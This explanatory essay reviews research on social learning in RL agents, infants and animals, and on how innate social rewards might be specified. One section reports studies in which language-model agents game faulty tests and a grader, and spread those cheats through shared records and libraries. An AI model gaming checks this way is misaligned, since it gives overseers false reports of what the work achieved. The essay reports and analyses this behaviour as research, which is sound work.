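The agent copied bad experts as faithfully as good ones. If the expert showed it a wrong order, the agent followed and kept repeating the mistake after the expert had left. Bhoopchand and colleagues point out that the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training, so it had no reason to learn when to doubt one. They suggest training with a mixture of good and bad experts. Task reward can teach an agent to ignore bad experts, but only if the agent meets them during training.

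### A world where experts didn't help

These methods may not carry over to richer worlds. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025) tried Ndousse and colleagues' approach in a game modelled on Minecraft, where agents gather materials, make tools and fight off monsters (*An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*). Out of 22 achievements, learners that couldn't see the experts averaged 15.4 per episode, learners that could see them averaged 14.4, and learners that could see them and also had an auxiliary loss averaged 15.4. Transmission was about zero by Bhoopchand and colleagues' measure.

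However, the experts averaged only 15.8, so the learners had almost nothing to gain from them. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether novices can learn from much better experts in this game.

Ye and colleagues noticed that their agents didn't stay close enough to watch one another, so they added a reward for proximity. The agents learned to follow each other, but the reward didn't produce the social learning it was meant to encourage. They also collected less reward from the game, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer resources.

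The agents did benefit from one another in a different way. In a group of four that learned from scratch, other agents had built more than 90 percent of the crafting tables that an agent used. This didn't require an agent to learn anything from the others, since any agent can use a table it finds.

### Copying without reading minds

So far the learners have picked up behaviour. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, show that a learner can also acquire an expert's knowledge of which places are valuable and how the environment is structured, using simple cues and no insight into the expert's mind.

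Their learner searches a 10 × 10 grid with walls and four special squares worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. Moves that earn nothing cost a point each. For ten episodes it can watch an expert that already knows the grid, and for the next ten it is alone. The learner uses one of two cues:

- It sometimes steps towards the expert. Suppose its own policy gives each of four directions a 25 percent chance, and the cue has a weight of 0.6. If the expert is to the right, the chance of going right becomes 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1 = 70 percent.
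- It adds a bonus to the value of any action it sees the expert take in a particular square. This rule comes from the pseudo-reward that Najar and colleagues used to explain human copying.

The researchers gave each cue to two kinds of learner. A *model-free* learner stores only the value of each action. A *model-based* learner also learns where each action leads and uses this to simulate moves.

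All the social learners did better than the solitary ones while the expert was there. After the expert left, the performance of the model-free learner that had been stepping towards it collapsed, falling below that of a model-free learner that had never seen an expert. It had learned good values only for squares along the expert's routes and couldn't work out the rest. The model-based learner that had also been stepping towards the expert kept improving and ended up best of all. Learners that used the value bonus kept performing at a steady, high level.

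Model-based learners that had watched the expert also built maps more like the expert's than solitary learners did, especially near the rewards. The cues led them through the squares that mattered, which they mapped for themselves without receiving the expert's map or trying to infer it. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards or moved the starting squares, the model-based social learners soon recovered.

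Keßler and colleagues wrote the tendency to copy into the program by hand, so "emergent" in the title refers to these maps and values. They also had to keep the learners from relying too much on the expert. When they tuned all the settings for the best score with the expert present, the resulting learning rates were so low that the learners hardly learned from their own experience. They used the learning rates from the solitary learners instead.

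The simulations don't include a learner that reasons about the expert's mind, so they can't show that simple cues work as well as such reasoning. Both cues also assume that the expert wants what the learner wants. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) describes a model that infers what others believe and want, so it can learn even from agents with different goals. That model closely matched people's behaviour in a complex social learning game. Keßler and colleagues have yet to test their model on people.

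### Language models that take up cheating

AI agents built on language models can also pick up habits from each other, including bad ones. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave such agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions told agents not to write code specially to pass a test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it wrote code specially to pass the faulty test.

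When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

These figures probably overstate the teammate's influence, because the team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, which encouraged cheating even when nobody had cheated yet. In an experiment that varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record, cheating still rose sharply, from 44 percent with none to 96 percent with one.

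Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, and several of them help to show what the agents were responding to. These results all come from the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 7% |
| A working cheat with no author | 20% |
| Only the sentence about acceptance | 44% |
| Its own earlier cheat, marked as accepted | 86% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 100% |
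| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. Still, an agent's own accepted cheat had nearly as much effect as a teammate's, which suggests that most of the effect didn't depend on another agent.

Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why the sentence about acceptance was enough to make many agents cheat. The record also gives agents a method, since it includes code that passes a test they can't pass honestly. That would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats. Both probably contribute.

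Lind and colleagues define social learning as learning from stimuli that come at least partly from other individuals. The models' weights never changed, so this result fits the definition only if a change within one conversation counts as learning. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent.

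So these agents were already inclined to copy because of their earlier training, whereas Ndousse and colleagues' novices discovered by trial and error that copying helps. Language models first learn to predict human writing, which is a kind of imitation learning. Developers then train them to give answers that people prefer, which may well have rewarded going along with others. The experiments therefore can't show that the habit arose without any social reward.

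Cheating does not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds on one problem, but on another problem all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

Cheating has also spread between agents without an experimenter planting the first cheat. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. After they had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved. Some agents were reluctant at first but gave in to competitive pressure.

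Outside a controlled experiment, it is harder to tell whether agents influenced each other or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this doubt about agents that shared exploits on a message board. They probably wouldn't have found the board unless they had already been looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoids the problem in most of the experiments by choosing which agents see a cheat.

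### What the designer still has to build in

The table compares social rewards with emergent social learning:

| | Built-in social reward | Emergent social learning |
|---|---|---|
| What must the designer supply? | A formula for attention, influence or copying, a weight, and often access to other agents' networks | Competent experts, a task that is costly to learn alone, and usually an auxiliary loss |
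| When does copying stop? | When it costs more task reward than the social reward is worth | When the agent can do as well by itself |
| Does the agent drop bad models? | Only if copying them is costly enough, since a good copy of a bad model still earns the social reward | It can, if it met bad models in training |
| What happens when experts leave? | The social reward stops, and the agent may go looking for company | The agent is often helpless, unless it also practised alone |

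The middle column is based mostly on reasoning about what the rewards favour. Lee and colleagues found that a joint-attention reward helped novices learn beside an expert. The closest thing to a direct test of the drawbacks is Ye and colleagues' proximity reward, which kept agents together but lowered their scores.

The successful emergent cases also contain a push towards other agents, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. The clearest example is Bhoopchand and colleagues' attention loss, which trains the network to keep track of the other player and requires that player's position during training. This loss refers to other agents as directly as any social reward does. Ndousse and colleagues' loss doesn't refer to other agents, but they put the novice in a world with skilled companions, visible signs of success and heavy penalties for exploring alone. Borsa and colleagues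 used a teacher with the same goal as the learner and information about where to find it.

Calling all of this "built in" could stretch the term. Children grow up among adults who know more than they do, and many mistakes are dangerous, so nobody has to design those conditions. A general habit of predicting what comes next might also replace Ndousse and colleagues' loss. The attention loss is harder to get without building it in. Bhoopchand and colleagues think it might be unnecessary in a simpler world or for a more powerful learner, but the agents in their experiments learned nothing without it.

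They compare this loss to how humans and many animals tend to notice the movements of living things. If that tendency works the same way, evolution could have made infants keep track of people without making it rewarding to watch them. Lind and colleagues also rely on inherited biases in their account of animals, even though their learning rule treats a companion like any other stimulus. Some of these biases make an animal respond to other animals in a particular way. Other biases let the sight or sound of a companion act as a reward, and only these would be built-in social rewards.

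## Are humans born wanting to watch other people and get responses from them?

Newborn babies turn towards faces, but this alone doesn't show that they are born wanting to see people. That idea combines three claims. The orienting claim is that newborns turn towards people more than towards other things. The reward claim is that infants will learn to do things that bring people into view or get a response from them. The origins claim is that infants have this reward from birth, rather than acquiring it because people keep bringing milk and warmth.

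Someone could look at faces automatically without finding them rewarding. For example, a robot could be built to turn its camera towards any face, but if its reward function had no term for faces, it would never learn to press a button that makes one appear. To show that people are rewarding, researchers therefore need to see someone learn a new action, make an effort or give something up for company. Showing that the reward is innate also requires finding it before the learner could have linked people with food and comfort.

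The strongest evidence is for an inborn tendency to look toward other people. There is also good evidence that adults and other animals find company rewarding, but it is much less certain that humans are born finding it rewarding.

### Faces at birth

Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues (2011), in *The Evolution of Social Orienting*, showed the same kind of pictures to 13 human newborns, aged one to five days, and 40 newly hatched chicks. One picture was a photograph of a woman's face, and the other was a scrambled version with the same colours and mix of coarse and fine detail. The chicks had never seen a face, because they hatched in darkness and lived alone in white-lined cages, and the researchers covered their eyes when handling them. On its second day, each chick spent six minutes in a runway with one picture at each end.

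| Measure | Newborns | Chicks |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that were towards the face | 61% (1.0) | 59% (0.5) |
| Time looking at the face (babies) or near it (chicks) | 78% (1.5) | 71% (0.6) |

The numbers in brackets are effect sizes, calculated from the published statistics. Each is the gap between the average and an even split, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The figure of 1.5 is very uncertain because it comes from only 13 babies. The people who scored the babies' eye movements could see the pictures reflected in the babies' eyes, though they didn't know what the researchers expected to find.

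The chick results are important because the babies had already had at least a day to learn about faces. Of the 40 chicks, 29 went to the face first.

A scrambled picture doesn't look like an object, so it is a weak comparison for a face. Earlier researchers used closer matches, such as a face outline with the features upside down, and newborns still preferred the normal arrangement. *Fetuses show preference for face-like patterns* (Hedrih, 2025) reports that even fetuses turn more towards a face-like pattern of lights shone through the wall of the uterus than towards the same pattern upside down. If that result holds up, learning after birth can't explain the preference.

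Researchers still disagree about whether the bias is specifically for faces. *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* attributes it to general properties of a young visual system. For example, newborns may prefer patterns with more in the top half, such as two eyes above a mouth. Johnson, Senju and Tomalski (2014), in *The two-process theory of face processing*, object that newborns lose their preference for upright faces when light and dark are reversed, even though the pattern is still top-heavy. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* replies that the reversal may just make the patterns harder to tell apart. On either account, the bias only has to pick out faces from among the things a newborn normally sees.

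### A detector and a learner

In 1991 John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed that infants come to recognise faces through two processes. An inborn detector called Conspec turns newborns towards anything with roughly the layout of a face. Infants therefore see many faces, and a learning system called Conlern uses this experience to become skilled at telling them apart.

This theory doesn't require newborns to find faces rewarding. Conspec can do its job as a reflex, like the robot's camera.

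Morton and Johnson took the idea from *filial imprinting*, in which a chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees. Johnson and colleagues note that chicks will imprint on almost any moving object larger than a matchbox, yet in the wild they reliably imprint on their mother. Experiments that damaged a brain region called IMM helped to explain why. Chicks trained on a rotating red box largely lost their preference for it, but chicks trained on a stuffed hen kept most of theirs. The damage also left the unlearned preference for hen-like objects intact. So one system seems to direct the chick's attention to hens, and another learns about whatever the chick is looking at.

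The detector is crude. Chicks raised in the dark preferred a stuffed hen to a box covered in scrambled pieces of hen, but they liked a stuffed duck or polecat just as much as the hen.

Monkeys show a similar pattern. Macaques that had never seen a face preferred faces to objects, but didn't prefer monkey faces to human ones. Those that then saw only human faces for a month could tell human faces apart far better than monkey faces, while those that saw only monkey faces became better at telling monkey faces apart.

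Johnson and colleagues think the face detector in human newborns lies beneath the cortex. Newborns with one eye covered preferred face-like patterns only when the patterns appeared on the outer side of the open eye's view, which mainly feeds pathways beneath the cortex.

The preference for faces seems to disappear some time after birth and then return. According to *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years*, most studies with still pictures find no preference between one and three months, then a consistent one after three and a half months. Infants' fussiness may mask a real preference during the gap. But the gap is consistent with an early reflex that fades before a learned interest takes over, and a constant innate reward for seeing faces explains it less well.

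### Walking dots

Movement may reveal a living thing even when its face is hidden. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) reduced a film of a walking hen to 13 points of light on its main joints. They tested 765 chicks hatched in darkness, with 95 or 100 for each pair of animations.

The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near a rigid hen shape that rotated, or near dots that moved at random. But they didn't prefer the walking hen to a version with the dots shifted out of place, or to a walking cat. So they responded to the way animals move in general. This could lead a chick to approach a cat that might eat it, but a newly hatched chick is much more likely to meet its mother first.

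Miura and Matsushima (2016), in *Biological motion facilitates filial imprinting*, add that the preference has to be triggered. In their earlier work, chicks clearly preferred the walking hen after watching any moving dots, even random ones. Vallortigara and colleagues had put their chicks on a treadmill in the dark for half an hour before the test, which may have had the same effect. A chick therefore doesn't have to learn what walking looks like, but it may need some experience before the preference appears.

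Miura and Matsushima also tested whether the preference helps chicks to learn. Chicks watched a red animation for two one-hour sessions, then chose between red and yellow. The ten that had watched a walking chick preferred red more strongly than the ten that had watched the same shape slide in a straight line. This supports the idea that a detector guides the learner. However, the chicks that approached an animation most often were generally not the ones that later preferred its colour most, which is evidence against the idea that approaching it made them learn.

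The evidence from human newborns is weaker. Two-day-old babies look longer at the walking hen than at randomly moving dots or an upside-down hen. Researchers used a hen because the babies could not have seen one, although *Anomalous Perception of Biological Motion in Autism* notes that experience in the womb could still have influenced the result. But newborns don't prefer a walker to its scrambled version, according to *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*. An early study also found no preference for a walker over moving dots at two months.

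In *Four-Day-Old Human Neonates Look Longer at Non-Biological Motions*, Méary, Kitromilides and colleagues (2007) found the opposite preference. Their babies looked longer at a dot whose speed broke the regular patterns of animal movement, perhaps because it surprised them. We can't tell from looking time alone whether a baby looks at something because it is attractive or because it is unexpected.

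Some related findings in chicks have also failed to hold up. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to replicate a reported preference for slowly rotating objects and found that chicks preferred fast ones. *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* reports no preference for objects that keep the same end in front, as walking animals do. Neither study directly casts doubt on the results for faces or walking dots, but they are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one chick experiment.

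### Working for company

Adult animals will work to see or be with others of their kind, which a reflex would not make them do. *The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2019) describes isolated rats that learned to press a bar for contact with another rat, and pressed more when the bar gave them fuller contact. Isolated starlings worked just to see a picture of another starling. *Characterizing the mechanisms of social connection* (Delgado, Fareri and Chang, 2023) reports that rodents will pass up addictive drugs for time with a companion. People will pay more to relive a happy memory that involves others than one that doesn't.

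Going without company can also make people want it more. In a later experiment, Tomova and colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours alone and, on another day, ten hours without food. According to a summary by Delgado and colleagues, isolation made people crave company much as fasting made them crave food. The strength of both cravings was related to activity in parts of the midbrain that use dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in wanting things.

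Two mechanisms may be involved. In mice, one group of dopamine cells drives the search for company after a day alone, while a different group helps make company rewarding. Tomova and colleagues compare this to the difference between relieving hunger and enjoying food. In a reward function, these would be separate terms, a penalty for being alone and a bonus for contact.

The comparison with hunger is imperfect. Isolated rodents also eat more and take more alcohol and morphine, so isolation may increase their appetite for rewards in general. Long isolation can also make rodents and people withdraw from company.

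The research as a whole is also less conclusive than its size suggests. Stijovic, Siegel and colleagues, in *Defining Social Reward*, reviewed 384 experimental studies published up to May 2022, with 42,118 human and animal subjects, and found no agreed definition of a social reward. The human and animal studies differed so much that it's hard to compare them:

| | Human studies | Animal studies |
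|---|---|---|
| Number of studies | 276 | 108 |
| Reward involved a two-way exchange | 17% | 82% |
| Another person or animal was physically present | 15% | 95% |
| Median length of the reward | About 2 seconds | 10 minutes |

Half of the human studies used feedback on performance, such as a smiling photograph after a correct answer, so a person might like the smile or just like being right. Fewer than 10 percent of the human studies measured effort, and fewer than 10 percent measured what people would pay or give up, although these are the most direct ways to tell a reward from something that only attracts attention.

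In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer let babies less than three days old choose between two recordings by changing the rhythm of their sucking. Most learned the rhythm that played their mother's voice instead of another woman's. This is good evidence that a human voice can be rewarding within days of birth. But the babies had heard their mothers for months in the womb, so the reward may have come from familiarity.

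### Is it just milk and warmth?

Tomova and colleagues call social contact a primary reward, partly because animals will work for it even when experimenters haven't paired it with anything else. This evidence is inconclusive because an animal raised in a group has experienced social contact alongside other rewards throughout its life. Stijovic and colleagues cite other researchers who think social rewards are secondary, acquired early in life because other people provide food and shelter.

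In the 1950s, Harry Harlow tested the role of food in attachment by raising infant monkeys with two dummy mothers, one made of bare wire and one covered in cloth. Even the monkeys that got their milk from the wire mother spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one, so food alone can't explain their attachment. But soft cloth is comforting, and the dummies didn't respond to the monkeys, so the experiment can't show that monkeys are born wanting to be watched or to get responses.

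The best case for an innate reward comes from birds. In Miura and Matsushima's apparatus, a treadmill carried each chick about 30 centimetres backwards whenever it reached the screen, and chicks repeatedly ran back to pictures that had never brought them food or warmth. That running might be a reflex, but Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese reported in 1969 that day-old chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal to switch on a flashing light, the sort of object they readily imprint on. The birds learned to do this even though the light had never brought them food, but a flashing light isn't much like another bird.

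Human babies may not have the same drive as chicks. Rosa Salva and colleagues point out that a chick can walk within days of hatching and may lose its mother, so it needs to know whom to follow. A human newborn can't move around on its own, and needs adults to bond with it and look after it.

### When a parent stops responding

Wanting to watch people is different from wanting them to respond. The best-known test of whether infants want a response is the *still-face procedure*, which Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced in 1978. A parent plays with an infant as usual, then looks at the infant with a blank face and doesn't react for a minute or two, then starts playing again. When the parent stops reacting, infants a few months old typically smile less, look away and become upset, and they don't recover fully as soon as play resumes. A 2009 review by Judi Mesman and colleagues confirmed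 this pattern across many studies.

Infants often smile or call out at a parent's blank face before they give up, as if to get the parent to respond again. This suggests that the parent's responses had been rewarding, since animals often try harder for a while when an action stops bringing a reward. But by this age infants have had plenty of time to learn that smiling brings comfort and attention, so the reaction can't show that the reward is innate.

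When a parent holds a blank face, the infant loses the parent's movement, voice and warmth as well as the responses. Infants are less upset if the parent keeps touching them during this period, so lost comfort probably explains part of the effect.

Researchers have used delayed video to separate the effect of a mother's responsiveness from that of her warmth. Mother and baby first interact over a live video link, and then the baby sees a recording of the mother from a few minutes earlier. She is as lively and affectionate as before, but her smiles no longer fit what the baby is doing. In 1985, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen reported that babies of about two months turned away from the recording and seemed distressed, but the study was very small. In 1998, Philippe Rochat and colleagues found no such effect in two-month-olds. A year later, Jacqueline Nadel and colleagues did find it, using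 a smoother switch between the live and recorded pictures.

Even if the effect is real, babies could be reacting to a broken expectation. They have just learned that the mother replies, and then she stops. To show a drive to influence people, researchers would have to find that babies will learn something new to get the replies back.

Infants enjoy having an effect on things, even things that aren't people. In 1972 John Watson described two-month-olds with a mobile over their cots that turned when they pressed their heads against a pillow. After several days these infants smiled and cooed at the mobile much more than infants whose mobile turned by itself. Watson suggested that people become important to infants because people respond to them. If so, infants might start with a general reward for control, similar to empowerment, and only later come to find company rewarding.

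But infants who simply wanted control should prefer a rattle to a parent, because they can control it more reliably. György Gergely and Watson proposed in 1999 that at about three months infants lose interest in things they control perfectly, such as their own legs, and begin to prefer things that respond often but not always, as parents do. A reward for imperfect control could then draw infants to people even if they had no way to recognize a person, much as the influence reward drew Fernando and colleagues' agents to each other on the circle.

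### Autism and the social motivation theory

If an innate social reward shapes what children learn, children with a weaker one should develop differently. In *The social motivation theory of autism* (2012), Coralie Chevallier and colleagues proposed that autistic children find people less rewarding from early in life, so they pay less attention to people and get less practice at understanding them. The simulated infant that found faces unpleasant hardly ever followed gaze as a result, which shows that such a chain of events is possible.

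The evidence from infants is mixed. In 2013 Warren Jones and Ami Klin reported that boys who were later diagnosed with autism looked at people's eyes about as much as other boys at two months, but less and less after that. This counts against the idea that the diagnosed boys were born without a reflex to look at eyes. It would fit a weak built-in reward for looking at them, but only 11 of the boys had a diagnosis.

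*Scaffolded reaching experiences encourage grasping activity in infants at high risk* compares face preferences in infants who had practised reaching for toys. Infants at low risk of autism had an average preference score of 24 for faces over toys, and infants at high risk had 14. The difference between the groups is smaller than its standard error of about 12, so the study gives little reason to think that the groups differed, even though only the low-risk score was clearly above zero.

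Researchers can deliberately weaken the bias in animals. *Face processing in animal models* describes chicks exposed to valproate, an anticonvulsant used to model autism. These chicks were worse at orienting to a stuffed hen, face-like patterns and lifelike movement. Valproate could affect many other aspects of brain development, so even if these chicks later had trouble with social learning, weak orienting might not be the cause.

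In *Being versus appearing socially uninterested* (2019), Vikram Jaswal and Nameera Akhtar dispute the theory's main assumption. Many autistic people say they want friends and feel lonely without them. Some avoid eye contact because it is uncomfortable or makes listening harder. Someone who looks away may therefore want company as much as anyone else. Similarly, a newborn may look at a face without wanting anything.

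Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, which he called the *double empathy problem*. Catherine Crompton and colleagues tested this in 2020 by passing a story along chains of people. Chains of autistic people preserved as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. In a larger study in 2025, the team found no difference between the three kinds of chain. This result weakens the evidence that mixed groups have special difficulty communicating, but it doesn't support the idea that autistic people communicate less well.

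If a baby signals interest in an unusual way, a parent may miss the signals and respond less often or at the wrong moments. A baby who started with an ordinary desire for responses could then gradually stop trying to get them. To an observer, that baby would look the same as one who found responses less rewarding to begin with. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to measure how hard a child will work for a partner who responds well to that child.

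## Could these rewards be parts of a specification of human social instincts?

Even if an experiment proved that babies are born wanting people to respond to them, a programmer still couldn't write code to give an AI the same drive, because "people" and "respond" aren't signals that arrive along a nerve. The experiment also wouldn't show how rewarding a response is, or when a baby has had enough.

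A specification that a programmer could use has to supply four things:

1. A trigger. The innate parts of the brain must be able to work out when to give the reward from signals they actually receive.
2. A link to concepts that the brain learns later, so that a drive that starts with faces can also respond to a letter or a phone call.
3. A size and a time course: how large the reward is, how fast it fades and what brings it back.
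4. Predicted behaviour, including some that rival explanations don't predict.

Thirst meets all four requirements fairly well. The brain senses the concentration of salt in the blood, and people learn which taps and shops supply water. The drive grows as the body dries out, fades soon after a drink, and makes animals work for water. No social drive has been described nearly as well. Lee and colleagues' joint-attention reward and Jaques and colleagues' first influence reward don't meet the trigger requirement, because computing them requires reading another agent's network.

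### A part that learns and a part that steers

Steven Byrnes has been working on how to specify human social instincts since 2019. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he asks for a specification close to readable computer code that also fits everyday behaviour, evolution and what neurons can do.

He divides the brain into two parts. The learning part includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts out more or less random, like an untrained neural network, and builds up everything a person knows. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of circuits that the genome specifies, and it supplies the brain's reward function.

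Asterisk cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. You would expect this if many separate rules evolved in those regions while the learning part of the brain had a more uniform design. But these regions also control breathing, sleep and body temperature, so the count can't show how many of the rules are social.

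The steering part has crude senses. It can pick out simple patterns, such as a face or a skittering spider, before the cortex has learned what either is, but it can't pick out a compliment. Suppose a friend tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute. You may feel a rush of pleasure, but your knowledge of Xiu consists of unlabeled patterns that formed in your cortex during your lifetime. If your friend had named Fang instead, the patterns would have been similar, but you might have felt nothing. The preprint version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), uses the example of being insulted. In both cases the genome has to attach a reward to a concept that doesn't exist at birth. Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*.

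His solution starts with something simpler, the fear of spiders:

1. A detector in the brainstem reacts to something skittering. Your heart speeds up and your attention jumps to the spider.
2. A *short-term predictor* in the learning part takes your current thoughts as its input and learns to predict this reaction.
3. After some experience, a web or the word "spider" is enough to set off the prediction.
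4. The steering part can treat the prediction as if the detector had fired, so your heart races when somebody says there is a spider behind you.

The genome only has to connect the predictor to the reaction. It doesn't have to specify which cells will represent spiders.

*Social drives 1* explains why the prediction has to feed into the reward. If only the detector could produce a penalty, you could stop the penalty from seeing a spider by closing your eyes. You might stay uneasy for a while out of habit, but with no further penalty the unease would fade, and you would learn that closing your eyes solves the problem. If the prediction can also produce the penalty, a spider you know about stays unpleasant with your eyes shut. Similarly, a friend's distress can keep bothering you after the friend has left the room.

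### Reading another person's feelings

Byrnes proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices, ways of walking and touch all turn on the same "person" signal, and that a predictor helps turn it on when you merely think about somebody.

A designer could create a simple attention reward that is slightly positive whenever the flag is on. Byrnes thinks people have a reward like this, and in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) he suggests giving an AI something similar.

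Caring how another person feels requires a more complex mechanism. Suppose your boss, Zoe, walks in looking stressed. Byrnes hypothesizes that your brain has two separate predictors of stress. One uses what you see, and has learned that Zoe's visits are stressful for you. The other uses your sense of your own body, and has learned the seemingly trivial fact that a feeling of stress goes with being stressed.

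When you notice Zoe, the person flag briefly turns your attention away from your own body. For a fraction of a second, the areas that represent bodily feelings can represent whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe. The idea of stress becomes active, and the second predictor responds as if the stress were yours. Because the person flag is on, the steering part treats the stress as Zoe's.

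The second predictor must not learn during these moments. If it did, it would learn from cases where the idea of stress came up while your body was calm, and it would gradually stop responding to other people's stress. In Byrnes's account, it learns only while you are attending to your own body.

This mechanism limits what an innate social drive can respond to. The steering part has signals for stress, pain and pleasure, but none for things like saxophones. Byrnes concludes that innate drives can respond to what somebody seems to feel, but not directly to what they see or think. If that's right, people can't have an innate reward for changing another person's beliefs, or an innate version of Lee and colleagues' reward that depends on recognizing what the other person is looking at. A cruder innate reward might still be possible, such as one for looking in the same direction as somebody else.

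The proposal also changes the correspondence problem but doesn't remove it. A child no longer has to match another person's movements to its own, but it must connect another person's frown with a feeling it has had itself. The situation can help, because if losing a game makes a child sad, seeing a friend lose brings sadness to mind. The child has to learn these connections, so the drive could be innate but have very little effect in a newborn.

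Byrnes is confident about the detectors and the predictors, and less confident about the reading of feelings. He says the specific drives he builds from these parts are even more speculative, and "oversimplified at best".

### One circuit, several rewards

In Byrnes's account, the steering part also keeps track of whether the person you're thinking about is a friend or an enemy, and of how much is at stake. It measures the stakes by *arousal*, a brief jump in alertness when you notice the person. He draws the circuit as a diagram, but a simple formula captures the idea:

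social reward = person flag × friendliness × arousal × other person's apparent pleasure

Let friendliness run from −1 for an enemy to 1 for a friend, arousal from 0 to 1, and apparent pleasure from −1 for misery to 1 for delight. With some invented numbers:

| Who seems pleased | Friendliness | Arousal | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbour | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Your boss | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
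| A rival | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.36 |

If you like your neighbour and your boss equally, your boss's mood still matters more to you because more depends on it. When a rival is pleased, you feel bad rather than good.

Byrnes calls the result Sympathy Reward when it comes from a friend's feelings in general, and Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about you at the time. The same circuit can produce both, depending on when it fires. Eye contact strongly activates the person detectors, and someone making it is usually thinking about you. You will learn to want people to be pleased with you if the circuit fires mostly at such moments, and to want them to be happy if it fires mostly when you overhear or glimpse people who haven't noticed you.

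The theory therefore predicts that people whose arousal is generally low will react to eye contact but hardly at all to a voice across the room, so they should care more about status relative to compassion. Byrnes hasn't checked this and doesn't consider it a strong prediction. He also suggests that many autistic people have the opposite pattern, because eye contact overwhelms them and they avoid it. But many autistic people say they want friends, which is hard to reconcile with his suggestion unless wanting friends and wanting admiration are quite separate.

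Approval Reward resembles the influence reward in that agent A gains when its behaviour changes something in agent B. But the change must be in B's feelings, and if B is a friend, B must end up pleased. Byrnes also proposes a drive to feel feared, in which A gains from B's fear or submission. Jaques and colleagues' formula would reward A equally for B's smile and B's flinch if A's action increased the probability of each equally. On Byrnes's account, the brain rewards them through two different circuits.

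The theory's weak point is that its circuit has so many adjustable quantities that it can fit almost any behaviour after the fact. If somebody ignores a suffering friend, Byrnes can say that they weren't paying attention, didn't see the friend as a person, had come to see the friend as an enemy, thought the friend unimportant or believed the friend was fine. All five happen, but to test the theory, researchers would have to measure some of the quantities separately. They may be able to measure arousal, since Byrnes notes that pupil size tracks it to within about a second.

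### Copying without a reward for copying

In *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, Byrnes originally gave two reasons why people copy those they admire. The first was that liking for a person spreads to things associated with them. If you adore Alice and Alice skateboards, you keep thinking of the two together, and ordinary learning moves the value of skateboarding towards the value of Alice. You then want to skateboard too, even without a reward for copying or any special social machinery.

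Byrnes withdrew this explanation in May 2025 because the learner would keep updating its values from the rewards it actually receives. Suppose your admiration for Alice has raised the value of skateboarding to 0.3, and each outing that brings no reward lowers it by 10 percent. After 20 such outings, the value is about 0.04. You would still find the thought of Alice skateboarding pleasant, because it includes Alice, but you would no longer feel that way about skateboarding yourself.

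The second reason was that you expect Alice to like you more if you skateboard, and it remains part of Byrnes's current theory. Alice needn't be there, since imagining her approval is slightly rewarding too. If this is right, copying depends on Approval Reward rather than on a reward of its own.

The two explanations predict different kinds of copying. If somebody copies a singer to win the singer's approval, we would expect them to copy the singer's jacket but not the singer's cough, and to stop if the singer finds imitators annoying. Somebody with an innate reward for copying might copy both the jacket and the cough.

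Evidence suggests that at least songbirds have a real copying reward. Young songbirds memorize an adult's song and practise it thousands of times. Asterisk reports that their dopamine neurons respond to whether each sung note is closer to the remembered song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals, as if practice were over. So the reward has a trigger, a link to something learned and even a time course. But a bird can hear its own song, which makes the match easy to compute. Asterisk also lists mimicry as a human instinct, but gives no comparable evidence for it.

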